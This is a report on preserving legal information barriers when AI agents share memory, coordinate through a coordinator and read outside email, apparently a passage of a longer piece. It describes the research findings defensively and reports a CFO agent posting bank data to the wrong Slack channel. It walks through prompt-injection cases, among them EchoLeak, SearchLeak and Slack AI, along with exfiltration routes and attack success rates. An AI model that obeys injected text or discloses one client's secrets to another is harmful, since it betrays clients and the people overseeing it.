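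The comparison with professionals also leaves out how the law treats them at a barrier. The law doesn't accept a lawyer's assurance in place of a screen, as in *LaSalle*. Firms trust Omar to decide what to tell the target's bankers, but they don't let Ines read Beta's memo and trust her to ignore it.

A firm could divide a model's work in the same way. Omar is entitled to the memo, so the model can help him by judging what belongs in an email, and he can correct the draft before sending it. The firm has already decided that Ines may not know the price, so the model doesn't need to judge whether to tell her.

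## What happens when agents share memory or pass work to one another?

Keeping Beta's price from Ines also means keeping it from any agent that works for her. This gets harder when agents save notes or pass work to one another, because the $42 figure can then reach the Alpha team even if every agent opens only files it has permission to open.

### How a saved note crosses the barrier

Suppose the firm runs one deal agent for all its lawyers. The agent searches documents with the permissions of whoever is asking, but keeps all its notes in one place.

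1. On Monday, Omar asks the agent to draft a timetable for Beta's board. It opens the price memo, which Omar may read.
2. When it finishes, it saves a note for next time: "Board limit is $42, no further approval before the auction."
3. On Thursday, Ines asks the agent for an opening bid. It searches the document store with her permissions, and Beta's memo stays out of the results.
4. The agent also searches its notes. Monday's note closely matches her question, so the software adds it to the context.
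5. The agent recommends $42.10.

The permission check worked on both days, but the barrier failed at step 2, when the memo's contents moved to a place with no ACL. The note could do the same damage even if it didn't mention Beta's board. "Offers for this target below $42 will probably lose" reads like general advice, and an agent might well save it as a lesson for everyone.

Researchers call this unintentional cross-user contamination, a phrase from the title of a study that *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) cites. It happens partly because developers built most agents to serve one person, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026). That paper introduces a test of 26 models in settings where several people with different roles and authority share an agent.

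Labelling each note with its owner's name doesn't solve the problem if the model still reads the note. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received several users' preferences, each marked with its owner, and an instruction that the current user's preferences took priority. Some agents still applied the wrong person's preferences, such as another user's naming convention in coding tasks or liking for business-class flights in service tasks. These mistakes involved taste and didn't reveal secrets, but a note marked "Beta only" would also be in the context when an agent chose a bid for Ines.

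### How a coordinating agent crosses it

Now suppose each team has its own agent with its own notes, and the senior partner has a coordinating agent that plans the week's work. The coordinator asks both teams' agents for a progress report. Beta's agent replies that the financing is settled, because the board won't go above $42. The coordinator then tells Alpha's agent to arrange funding for a bid of $42.10.

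Alpha's agent has never opened a Beta file or read a Beta note. The coordinator is in the same position as the risk managers in the German banks, who could see both sides and whose decisions affected one of them. Under a high-water mark, the coordinator would be labeled with both clients' names after receiving the two reports. It could then no longer write to either team's agent, which would be safe but would prevent it from coordinating their work.

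Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios to test how leakage varies across teams of two to ten agents, arranged as a coordinator with workers, as equals, or as a hierarchy. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to agents that only the larger arrangements included rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%. The 0% is true by definition, because the two-agent arrangement has no added agents, and Ogundoyin and Ikram treated every added agent as unauthorised. Leakage also varied 150-fold with the software that connected the agents, so a firm can't work out its risk from their arrangement alone.

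### What tests of agent teams have found

The largest of these tests is *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which has 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive facts, of which the task needed three. Five models each ran every scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if any unneeded sensitive fact appeared.

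The two-agent teams leaked in 27.2% of their final outputs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But the messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and their shared memory leaked in 46.7%. The attacks included in half of the scenarios made little difference, since messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without one.

In 41.7% of all runs, a message or the shared memory contained a leak but the final output did not. Since only 68.9% of runs leaked anywhere, a check of final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. In a separate set of harmless scenarios, a filter on final outputs cut leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%.

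The five models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of its messages and Mistral Large in 96.2%. But all five leaked more in messages than in outputs, which suggests that agents are less careful with each other than with users.

Newer models still have trouble. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 invented workplace scenarios. In each scenario, a team of colleagues who know different facts has to make a decision, such as who should take on a piece of work. One label on each fact records whether it should affect the decision, and a second records which colleagues may know it. The second label makes the test more relevant to information barriers than AgentLeak, because a fact can be useful for a task and still be off limits to the person doing it.

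These are averages across the eight models, all with a strong instruction to protect privacy and no memory:

| Arrangement | Irrelevant or private facts passed on | Hidden facts exposed to the wrong colleague | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 37% | 100% (by definition) | 96% | 72% |
| An agent each, with a coordinator | 26% | 15% | 70% | 49% |
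| An agent each, no coordinator | 19% | 16% | 57% | 53% |

Giving each person an agent prevented a lot of exposure, but the agents then missed many facts they needed. The researchers designed the tasks so that a team could finish them without improper disclosure, so the tradeoff comes from how the agents worked. The leak percentages reflect somewhat harsh scoring, which counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts.

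Gupta and colleagues then added memory to the third arrangement, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent got private notes and access to a store that all the agents could read and write. The share of needed facts that the agents gathered rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, and they sent fewer messages. But hidden facts also became available to the wrong colleague more often. That rate rose from 14.9–28.0%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 35.6–50.0%. The agents were reading facts from the shared store instead of asking each other for them, so the leaks now happened through the store.

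A fact counts as exposed here if it was in a store the colleague's agent could read, even if the colleague never saw it. Each memory lasted for only one task, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens between Omar's request on Monday and Ines's on Thursday. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which one user's private facts surfaced more often as tasks accumulated. Exposure during a deal that runs for months could therefore be worse than in this experiment, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

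When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 42.9% of facts that looked useful for the decision and shouldn't have affected it. This is discouraging for a firm with rival clients, because Beta's price limit would look extremely useful to anyone planning Alpha's bid.

### Does a message count as a leak if nobody reads it?

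Much of what AgentLeak counts as a leak would not worry a compliance officer. If one of Beta's agents needs only the date of the board meeting and another sends it the whole price memo, the sender has ignored the need-to-know principle, but both agents work for Beta. A paralegal who gave an associate the whole file would have done much the same.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept this and distinguish three levels of seriousness. Sharing more than the task needs breaks a policy. It also raises the risk of a later breach, because somebody may read the logs or take over one of the agents. A breach occurs only when the information reaches someone who isn't authorised to have it. Their test measures the first level, and they don't claim that every case is a breach, but they argue that the first level alone may violate data protection laws that require organisations to use no more personal data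 than necessary.

Whether a message between agents crosses an information barrier should depend on whom the receiving agent works for. If Beta's agent sends Alpha's agent a message containing the $42 figure, the message has crossed the barrier even if no lawyer opens it, because Alpha's agent will use the figure to prepare work for Alpha. Whether machine reading is legally a breach is less settled. Deleting Alpha's agent's session may still undo the harm, but only if the firm notices in time, and a firm that checks only finished documents probably won't.

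A message to the coordinator is harder to classify. The partner may know both prices, so the coordinator may too, and Beta's agent can report the limit to it without breaching the barrier. The risk arises when the coordinator writes to Alpha's agent, because that message could reveal the limit. A firm that counted every internal message containing a secret would get thousands of alerts about permitted reports to the coordinator and could easily overlook a leak to the other side. It would do better to record each message's sender, recipient and client, and raise an alert only when information goes from one side to the other.

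### The agent that posted to the wrong channel

Shared connections can cause a leak without any attack, as in a case Business Insider reported in October 2026. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a "CFO" agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts. The agent had read-only access and instructions to send the report only to Mac, through a chat he shared with his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of his company's Slack. His head of product saw it and assumed Mac had meant to post the company's balance. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells Mac's account.

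In *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, Ancell (2026) reports that a user named Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his Grok Bot agents, and that all his agents used the same connections and shared one cloud computer. Sharing is part of the product's appeal. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok Bot, describes bots that remember conversations and exchange context while they work in parallel.

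This is one man's account of one mistake, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show which precautions failed. Read-only access stopped the agent from moving money but didn't limit where it could send what it had read. The instruction to report only to Mac depended on the agent choosing correctly between two destinations with similar names. If the finance agent had not been connected to the company's Slack, the same confusion would have produced an error message. Mac later disconnected everything, including his calendars and payments, which is effective but gives up most of the agents' intended uses.

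A law firm could easily repeat the mistake, since deal teams often have similar names. An agent working for Beta doesn't need permission to post in Alpha's channel.

### A separate memory for each matter

The simplest remedy for contaminated notes is to give every client matter its own store. When Ines starts a session on Alpha's bid, ordinary software, not the model, selects the store and opens only Alpha's notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced disclosures between users to searches of a shared pool of notes. In MemLeak's experiments with invented users, separating the stores blocked this route, as did filtering notes by owner or checking who owned each note before the model received it.

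Agent memory has to be stored by matter rather than by lawyer. Omar works for both Beta and Gamma. If his agent kept one set of notes for all his work, it could mention Beta's price while writing up a Gamma task, and Ines, who also works for Gamma, could read the result. Brewer and Nash's write rule prevents the same kind of leak through Gamma's files. Each session therefore has to stay with one matter from start to finish.

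An agent that can't use its official notes may still be able to write elsewhere. The same survey describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then switched off their memory. Some agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files. An agent without harmful goals may still save a summary in a shared folder for convenience.

Separating memory does little harm on a long deal, since Beta's agent still remembers everything it has done for Beta on that deal. But when the firm starts another matter, the agent has to relearn how a particular regulator likes its forms, or which data provider has errors in its accounts.

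Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, measured a similar loss. They had invented users work with seven agents, running models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on programming, spreadsheet and other computer tasks. The agents tried the tasks over three rounds and saved lessons after each one. Compared with no memory, these were the gains in the share of tasks completed:

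| Who can read the lessons | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the same user with the same agent | 4.3 |
| The same user with any agent | 8.8 |
| Everybody | 11.5 |
| A mixture, chosen for each lesson | 12.8 to 16.3 |

The strictest separation lost more than half of the benefit of sharing with everybody, but it kept 80% of users' preferences for how documents should be written, against 11% for the store that everybody could read. A lawyer with a separate memory for each matter would probably miss the shared tips less than these figures imply, because fixes for a software bug transfer between users more readily than lessons from a takeover do.

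The mixture did best because it shared general lessons and kept personal ones private. After each task, the software split the record into reusable and protected material and had a different model write notes from each. Notes from protected material could go only into the user's own stores. Wang and colleagues planted private facts in the agents' working files, and at most 0.02% of their checks found one in a store open to other users who shouldn't have seen it.

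That is a very low rate, but the planted facts were mostly personal details, such as those in a half-completed loan application. Document preferences turned up in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. A lesson drawn from Beta's deal would be harder to classify as private or shareable than either of these. "Boards in this industry approve about 8% more than they first offer" contains no name or price, but Alpha could work out Beta's limit from it. A firm could share notes about software and court forms between matters and keep anything about a deal within its own matter. It would lose some useful experience, but a fixed list of permitted topics is easier to defend than a model's classification of what is private.

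### Checking the audience before the model reads

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes keeping one shared memory and deciding note by note what may enter the agent's context. The software stores each note m with A(m), the set of people who were present when the agent recorded it. The note may enter the context only if everyone in the current conversation, V, is in that set (V ⊆ A(m)). If the software can't tell who is present, it lets in only public notes.

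Suppose the senior partner has a personal agent that joins conversations with both teams. If the agent takes a note while the partner talks with Omar, the note's audience is the two of them. The agent can retrieve it when they next speak, in any channel, but not when the partner speaks to Ines. This is close to Bhatt and colleagues' rule for documents, but it also works for notes, which have no ACL to check.

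In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden note entered the context. Liu points out that this follows from the rule itself, so the result mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. The result also depends on the messaging system correctly identifying everyone in the conversation.

The rule protects only against disclosure to people who are present. If the partner is alone with the agent and asks it to draft a note to Ines, Beta's price may enter the context because Ines is not present. Liu makes no claim about the safety of an agent's actions. To close this gap, the firm would have to count Ines as present as soon as the partner names her as a recipient.

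The rule also removes much of the continuity between conversations. Suppose the partner tells Omar and Ines, in separate conversations, when Gamma's hearing will take place. When all three meet, the agent can't use either note, because each was shared with only two of them. A lawyer who joins the Beta team in its fourth month was present for none of the earlier conversations, so the agent can't draw on them when that lawyer is in the room. Only the agent's owner can see summaries that combine several conversations. Liu accepts this overblocking because the alternative is to guess who already knows what.

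### Access rules on a shared memory

A firm could instead use its current record of walls and teams to decide who may read a note. A new member of the Beta team would then get access to Beta's old notes on the first day, and someone who left the team would lose it. Under Liu's rule, the person who left would keep access, because a note's audience is fixed when the agent records it.

Deciding who may read a note is difficult. *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the principle that writing to a shared memory must never widen the group who may see the information. If Omar opened both Beta's memo and Gamma's contract in one session, a note from that session should be open only to the people who may read both documents, who are Omar and the partner. Ines couldn't see the note even if it dealt only with Gamma. The firm would restrict fewer notes unnecessarily if lawyers kept their sessions short and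 worked for only one client in each, which is close to keeping separate memories.

Access rules also have to cover deletion. If Beta moves to another firm and asks its old firm to destroy its information, someone has to find every note derived from that information. *Always-On Agents* describes a benchmark by Ren and colleagues that tests whether agents with shared memory can do this reliably while still answering legitimate requests from people in different roles. If each matter has a separate store, the firm can delete the whole store, but it still has to look for copies elsewhere.

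### Filtering what agents tell each other

These rules for notes don't restrict live messages, so the coordinator needs its own control. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed protected facts from messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate reason to share something.

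That filter worked from a list of the facts to protect. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, has to detect the sensitive facts itself, then checks whether the recipient may have them. It cut disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%. Removing every sensitive fact it detected, whoever the recipient, cut disclosure to 28.3% but let through only 20.5% of the legitimate disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS. Checking the recipient therefore preserves much more useful communication, but it doesn't help with sensitive facts that the filter fails to detect, which accounted for 95.5% of the remaining disclosures.

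A rate of 29% is far too high for messages between rival bidders' agents, and Alpha's agent has no good reason to exchange messages with Beta's. The firm can leave out the connection, as Mac could have done with Slack. The coordinator could then collect each team's progress through a form with fixed entries, such as the next deadline and the number of lawyers needed, and have no way to send free text to either team. The partner would lose some of the coordinator's help. For instance, the coordinator could no longer detect that both teams' valuations relied on the same faulty figure in the target's accounts, so the partner would have to read the valuations to find out.

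## What have prompt-injection cases revealed about the boundary?

Fixed forms can keep free text from passing between the firm's own agents, but the firm can't make outsiders use them. The target's bankers write to Omar in ordinary prose, and his agent reads their emails. If one of those emails contains instructions meant for the agent, the agent may follow them. This is prompt injection, and it can let someone with no account at the firm use Omar's access to Beta's files. Unlike the Copilot fault with labelled emails, it involves an attacker.

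### Why a model may obey what it reads

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

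A language model has no such separation. Omar's request, the firm's standing instructions and the bankers' email all enter the context as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token. Developers can mark the email as outside material, or train the model to give it less authority. David C argues that these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. They lower the chance that the model will follow instructions in the email, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

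The distinction is unclear in ordinary work too. If the bankers ask for a signed copy by Friday, Omar probably wants his agent to prepare one. An agent that ignored every request in an email would be safe but nearly useless, so Omar's agent has to judge which requests he would want it to act on.

The permission check at retrieval doesn't help here because Omar is allowed to open the price memo. The document store receives a valid request from his agent and cannot detect that the request originated with a banker.

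### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one tricked into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* explains where the name comes from. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates code. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for the output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

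Hardy blames the problem on the compiler drawing authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using. The code that wrote the output was originally correct, but it became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission, much as a firm might make a harmless assistant dangerous by connecting it to email.

His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. The customer would have had no token for the billing file to give the compiler. This works well for a compiler, which uses each token for a fixed purpose, but the text a language model reads can change what it uses its permissions for while it is running. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to focus on limiting the damage.

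### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has described when the damage can include theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

Omar's agent meets all three conditions if it can open Beta's memo, read the bankers' emails and send replies. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook because it isn't limited to email. Willison points out that any feature that contacts an outside address can carry data with it.

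An information barrier widens the second condition to include text written inside the firm. For an agent working on Beta's bid, anything the Alpha team can write and the agent can read is untrusted, even though a firm might otherwise reasonably trust its own staff's documents and worry only about text from outside.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that an outsider could extract an organisation's confidential data through Copilot by emailing an employee. The team named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct what happened in *EchoLeak*.

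The outsider needed no account and never used Copilot directly. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search picked up the email as relevant. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

The outsider could potentially reach anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf, including emails and internal files. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* also lists information from the employee's earlier chats with Copilot. At the firm advising Beta, an email to Omar could have exposed the price memo even though the memo's ACL was correct and Copilot had obeyed it.

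Microsoft already had safeguards against this kind of attack, and three kinds failed:

- A classifier was supposed to detect injected instructions in incoming text.
- An output filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers.
- A browser policy was supposed to limit which addresses the page could contact.

The classifier's failure isn't surprising, since an attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless ways. The failures of the filter and the browser policy are more instructive because both were ordinary software rules that didn't depend on a model's judgement. They failed because they didn't cover every case, and a fixed rule that gets a case wrong will get it wrong every time.

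The employee would have seen no sign that data had left. A document log probably wouldn't have revealed it either, since it would have recorded a permitted user's assistant opening a permitted file.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. It published an advisory on 11 June, when Aim disclosed the research, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

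EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft classed it as critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5. The scores differ partly because the higher one was calculated on the assumption that the flaw affected something beyond the faulty component's own security boundary, and the lower one on the assumption that it didn't.

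Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a deployed AI product. That claim is hard to reconcile with Willison's list of 14 products in which people had reported similar flaws between April 2023 and February 2025. EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral acknowledge was also a demonstration, stood out because it required so little from the victim.

They recommend keeping email from outsiders separate from internal documents in the model's context. This could well have stopped EchoLeak, but it would be awkward for Omar, whose replies to the bankers depend on both their emails and Beta's memo.

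### SearchLeak

The underlying confusion remained after EchoLeak was fixed. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the employee had to click a link once, and that the link went to a genuine Microsoft address, so software that checks for suspicious addresses would probably have allowed it.

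The attacker could then have obtained emails, calendar entries and indexed files that the employee had permission to see. Emails can contain login codes valid for a few minutes, so the attacker might also have got into other systems. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its severity score was only 6.5, partly because the attack required a click. The company fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had no evidence of misuse.

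Varonis advises organisations to reduce what Copilot can reach, so that any future flaw exposes less. This gives a firm with years of overshared files another reason to review permissions, but a review wouldn't protect Beta's memo from an attack on Omar, who needs access to it.

### Slack AI and the boundary between colleagues

The case most like a breach of an information barrier involved Slack, the workplace messaging service. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that someone could use Slack's AI assistant to extract data from private channels they didn't belong to. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the attacker needed an account in the same workspace as the victim, and the victim had to click a link in the assistant's answer. Because of the workspace requirement, the attacker would typically have been a colleague.

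Slack AI answered each person using public channels and that person's own private ones. Anyone in the workspace could write in a public channel, so the assistant might read a colleague's hostile text alongside the victim's private messages. If the Alpha and Beta teams had shared a workspace, the same flaw could have exposed the Beta team's private channel to someone on the Alpha team.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that it had insufficient evidence of a vulnerability, because everyone in a workspace is meant to be able to search public channels. Slack was right about public channels, but the danger came from putting content from a public channel and a private one in the same context. A review of permissions can miss this kind of flaw because the victim was entitled to read both channels. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack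 (2024) says it deployed a patch the same day and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

### The same weakness in other products

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects many similar reports, including cases at Salesforce, Google and Anthropic. Text a stranger submitted through a web form could lead Salesforce's AI sales agent to disclose customer contacts. Google's programming tool Antigravity could expose code and login credentials after reading a hostile web page. A researcher, Ayush Paul, got Anthropic's Claude to disclose a user's name, home city and employer to an outside website. Anthropic said it had already found that problem internally.

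| Disclosed | Product | Boundary crossed | Evidence of misuse | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Slack AI | One colleague's private channels to another colleague | Demonstration; Slack knew of no misuse | Patched the day PromptArmor published |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Employee's files and emails to an outsider | Demonstration; Microsoft knew of no misuse | Fixed on Microsoft's servers in May |
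| September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Sales records to an outsider | Demonstration | Limited outgoing links to trusted addresses |
| November 2025 | Google Antigravity | Programmer's code and credentials to an outsider | Demonstration | Google listed it as a known issue and was working on it |
| June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | Employee's files and emails to an outsider | Demonstration; Microsoft knew of no misuse | Fixed on Microsoft's servers |
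| July 2026 | Claude | User's personal details to an outsider | Demonstration | Limited which pages Claude may open |

Willison observes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the ways data can leave. The model may still follow hostile text, but it can no longer send what it finds to the attacker. OpenAI now offers this as a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing connections. OpenAI says the setting doesn't keep injected instructions out of the material ChatGPT reads. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the setting for people at higher risk and says it isn't meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison likes the design but takes its existence to mean that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

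A vendor can block the routes by which data can leak only in its own product. If a law firm connects an assistant to a document store from one company and an email service from another, possibly no one outside the firm has checked whether the combination meets all three conditions.

### How often does this happen outside the laboratory?

Researchers demonstrated all six flaws in the table, and none of these accounts describes a real theft. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, though he expected somebody would. Attacks on AI systems have been widely publicized since 2023, so the absence of a famous theft is some evidence that successful attacks have been rare.

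But it is weak evidence, because the public records can't establish how often prompt injection has worked. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces EchoLeak's record, which lists exploitation as "none", meaning that nobody had reported any. Customers may not hold the logs that would reveal a theft, because the service runs on Microsoft's servers, and a victim of this flaw would have noticed nothing.

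Some records contain almost no detail. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes in one sentence another Copilot flaw that also scored 9.3, and marks it "Not Exploited". It estimates about a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. Microsoft had already issued a fix, so this forecast is weak evidence of what happened before then.

Counting the records would be no better, because researchers look for flaws in famous products. Copilot's repeated appearances may reflect its popularity more than its quality, and a law firm's in-house agent will probably never appear in the catalogue, however badly built it is. The count also depends on what qualifies. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) comes from a database that covers hazards as well as incidents, so a patched flaw nobody exploited can be listed beside a real breach.

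### How much better have models become?

Models have become much harder to manipulate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on this leading model of late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had ten attempts, and in 63% with a hundred. Attack success rates against some rival models reached 92%.

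By mid-2026, attack success rates were far lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's own tests of agents that use a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. A firm that builds its own agent on the same model may not get those safeguards. The success rate also depends on the task. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, VentureBeat found that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted programming task. When the model operated a computer through its screen,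 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also one regression. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model had become more resistant to injections from web pages and tools but less resistant to those in text that users paste in, as a lawyer would when copying the bankers' letter into a chat window. The model is probably less resistant to such text because it arrives as part of the user's own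 message.

Cheaper models, which firms are likely to use for sorting large volumes of email, are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

Most of these figures concern Anthropic's models because Anthropic publishes the most detail. VentureBeat notes that for its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested only one kind of connection, using attacks it already knew about. A firm comparing vendors could easily mistake a lack of published failures for evidence that a model is secure.

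### Is a small failure rate good enough?

Anthropic's staff have argued that the risk is now small, at least for its coding agent, Claude Code. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack the agent in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models running in "auto mode", in which software decides which actions to allow.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine approval request, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" all day. The comparison suggests that human approval would not solve the problem, although the study tested tired reviewers and did not measure resistance to hostile text.

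Willison doubts that the problem is solved and wants more independent confirmation. He has long argued that in security even 99% is a failing grade, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. An error rate usually describes failures that happen by chance, but an attacker can study the failures, change the wording and try again, usually with almost no effort.

The arithmetic is simple if each attempt has the same independent chance of success, p. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The bankers and their colleagues might send Omar 200 emails during the auction:

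| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 20 attempts | After 200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

The figure of 200 attempts is pessimistic for one auction, because nobody would put an attack in every email. It is less pessimistic for a firm that receives thousands of emails a day from the opposing side in its clients' disputes.

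Real attempts aren't independent either. If they were, the 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5 would have led to at least one success within a hundred attempts in 99% of cases, but the measured figure was 63%. Successful attacks, like accidental leaks, seem concentrated in particular situations. The formula therefore overstates the danger from repeating similar attacks. It can also understate the danger from an attacker who finds something the testers didn't think of, as the tests in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* showed.

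Even if Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts had been independent, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, there would be a 55% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Because the test covered only 72 scenarios, perhaps one in 24 comparable scenarios could still be vulnerable. The test also involved programming, so a firm would need a separate test for agents that read lawyers' email.

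The optimists are probably right about much everyday office work. If an agent that books meeting rooms obeys one hostile email in 10,000, the firm can cancel the booking. The same failure is much more serious for an agent with access to Beta's price, because the firm can't make the bankers forget the price once it leaks. The firm would also struggle to satisfy the *Bolkiah* test with a success rate that came from somebody else's experiment and might change with the next model version.

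Better models are still worth having, since a fall from 31.5% to 0.5% would prevent most attempts, but they shouldn't be the only thing keeping the bankers from the memo. David C endorses a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The bankers aren't allowed to open Beta's memo, so Omar's agent shouldn't be able to open it while summarising their email. The summary doesn't need the memo, but the reply does, so Omar would have to write the sentences about price himself.

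## Can tracking information flow enforce the barrier by design?

If Omar writes the sentences about price himself, the bankers' email can't make his agent reveal the memo, but he loses the help he wanted. Information-flow control (IFC) is less drastic. The agent is allowed to read both the memo and the email. Ordinary software outside the model labels everything the agent reads, works out a label for everything the agent writes, and checks that label before each action. A hostile email may still mislead the model, but the model doesn't run the check and can't turn it off.

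### Labels that list the permitted readers

The most useful label for an information barrier is a list of the people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft study, explain how software can combine such lists. Suppose one file is open to Ann, Bo and Cy and another to Ann, Cy and Di, and an agent summarises both. The summary may contain facts from either file, so only people who may read both should get it:

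{Ann, Bo, Cy} ∩ {Ann, Cy, Di} = {Ann, Cy}

The agent may email the summary to Ann, Cy or both. If it tries to copy in Bo, the software stops the email, even if the summary contains nothing from the second file. The software cannot reliably tell which parts of the context a model used, so it treats the summary as if the model used all of them.

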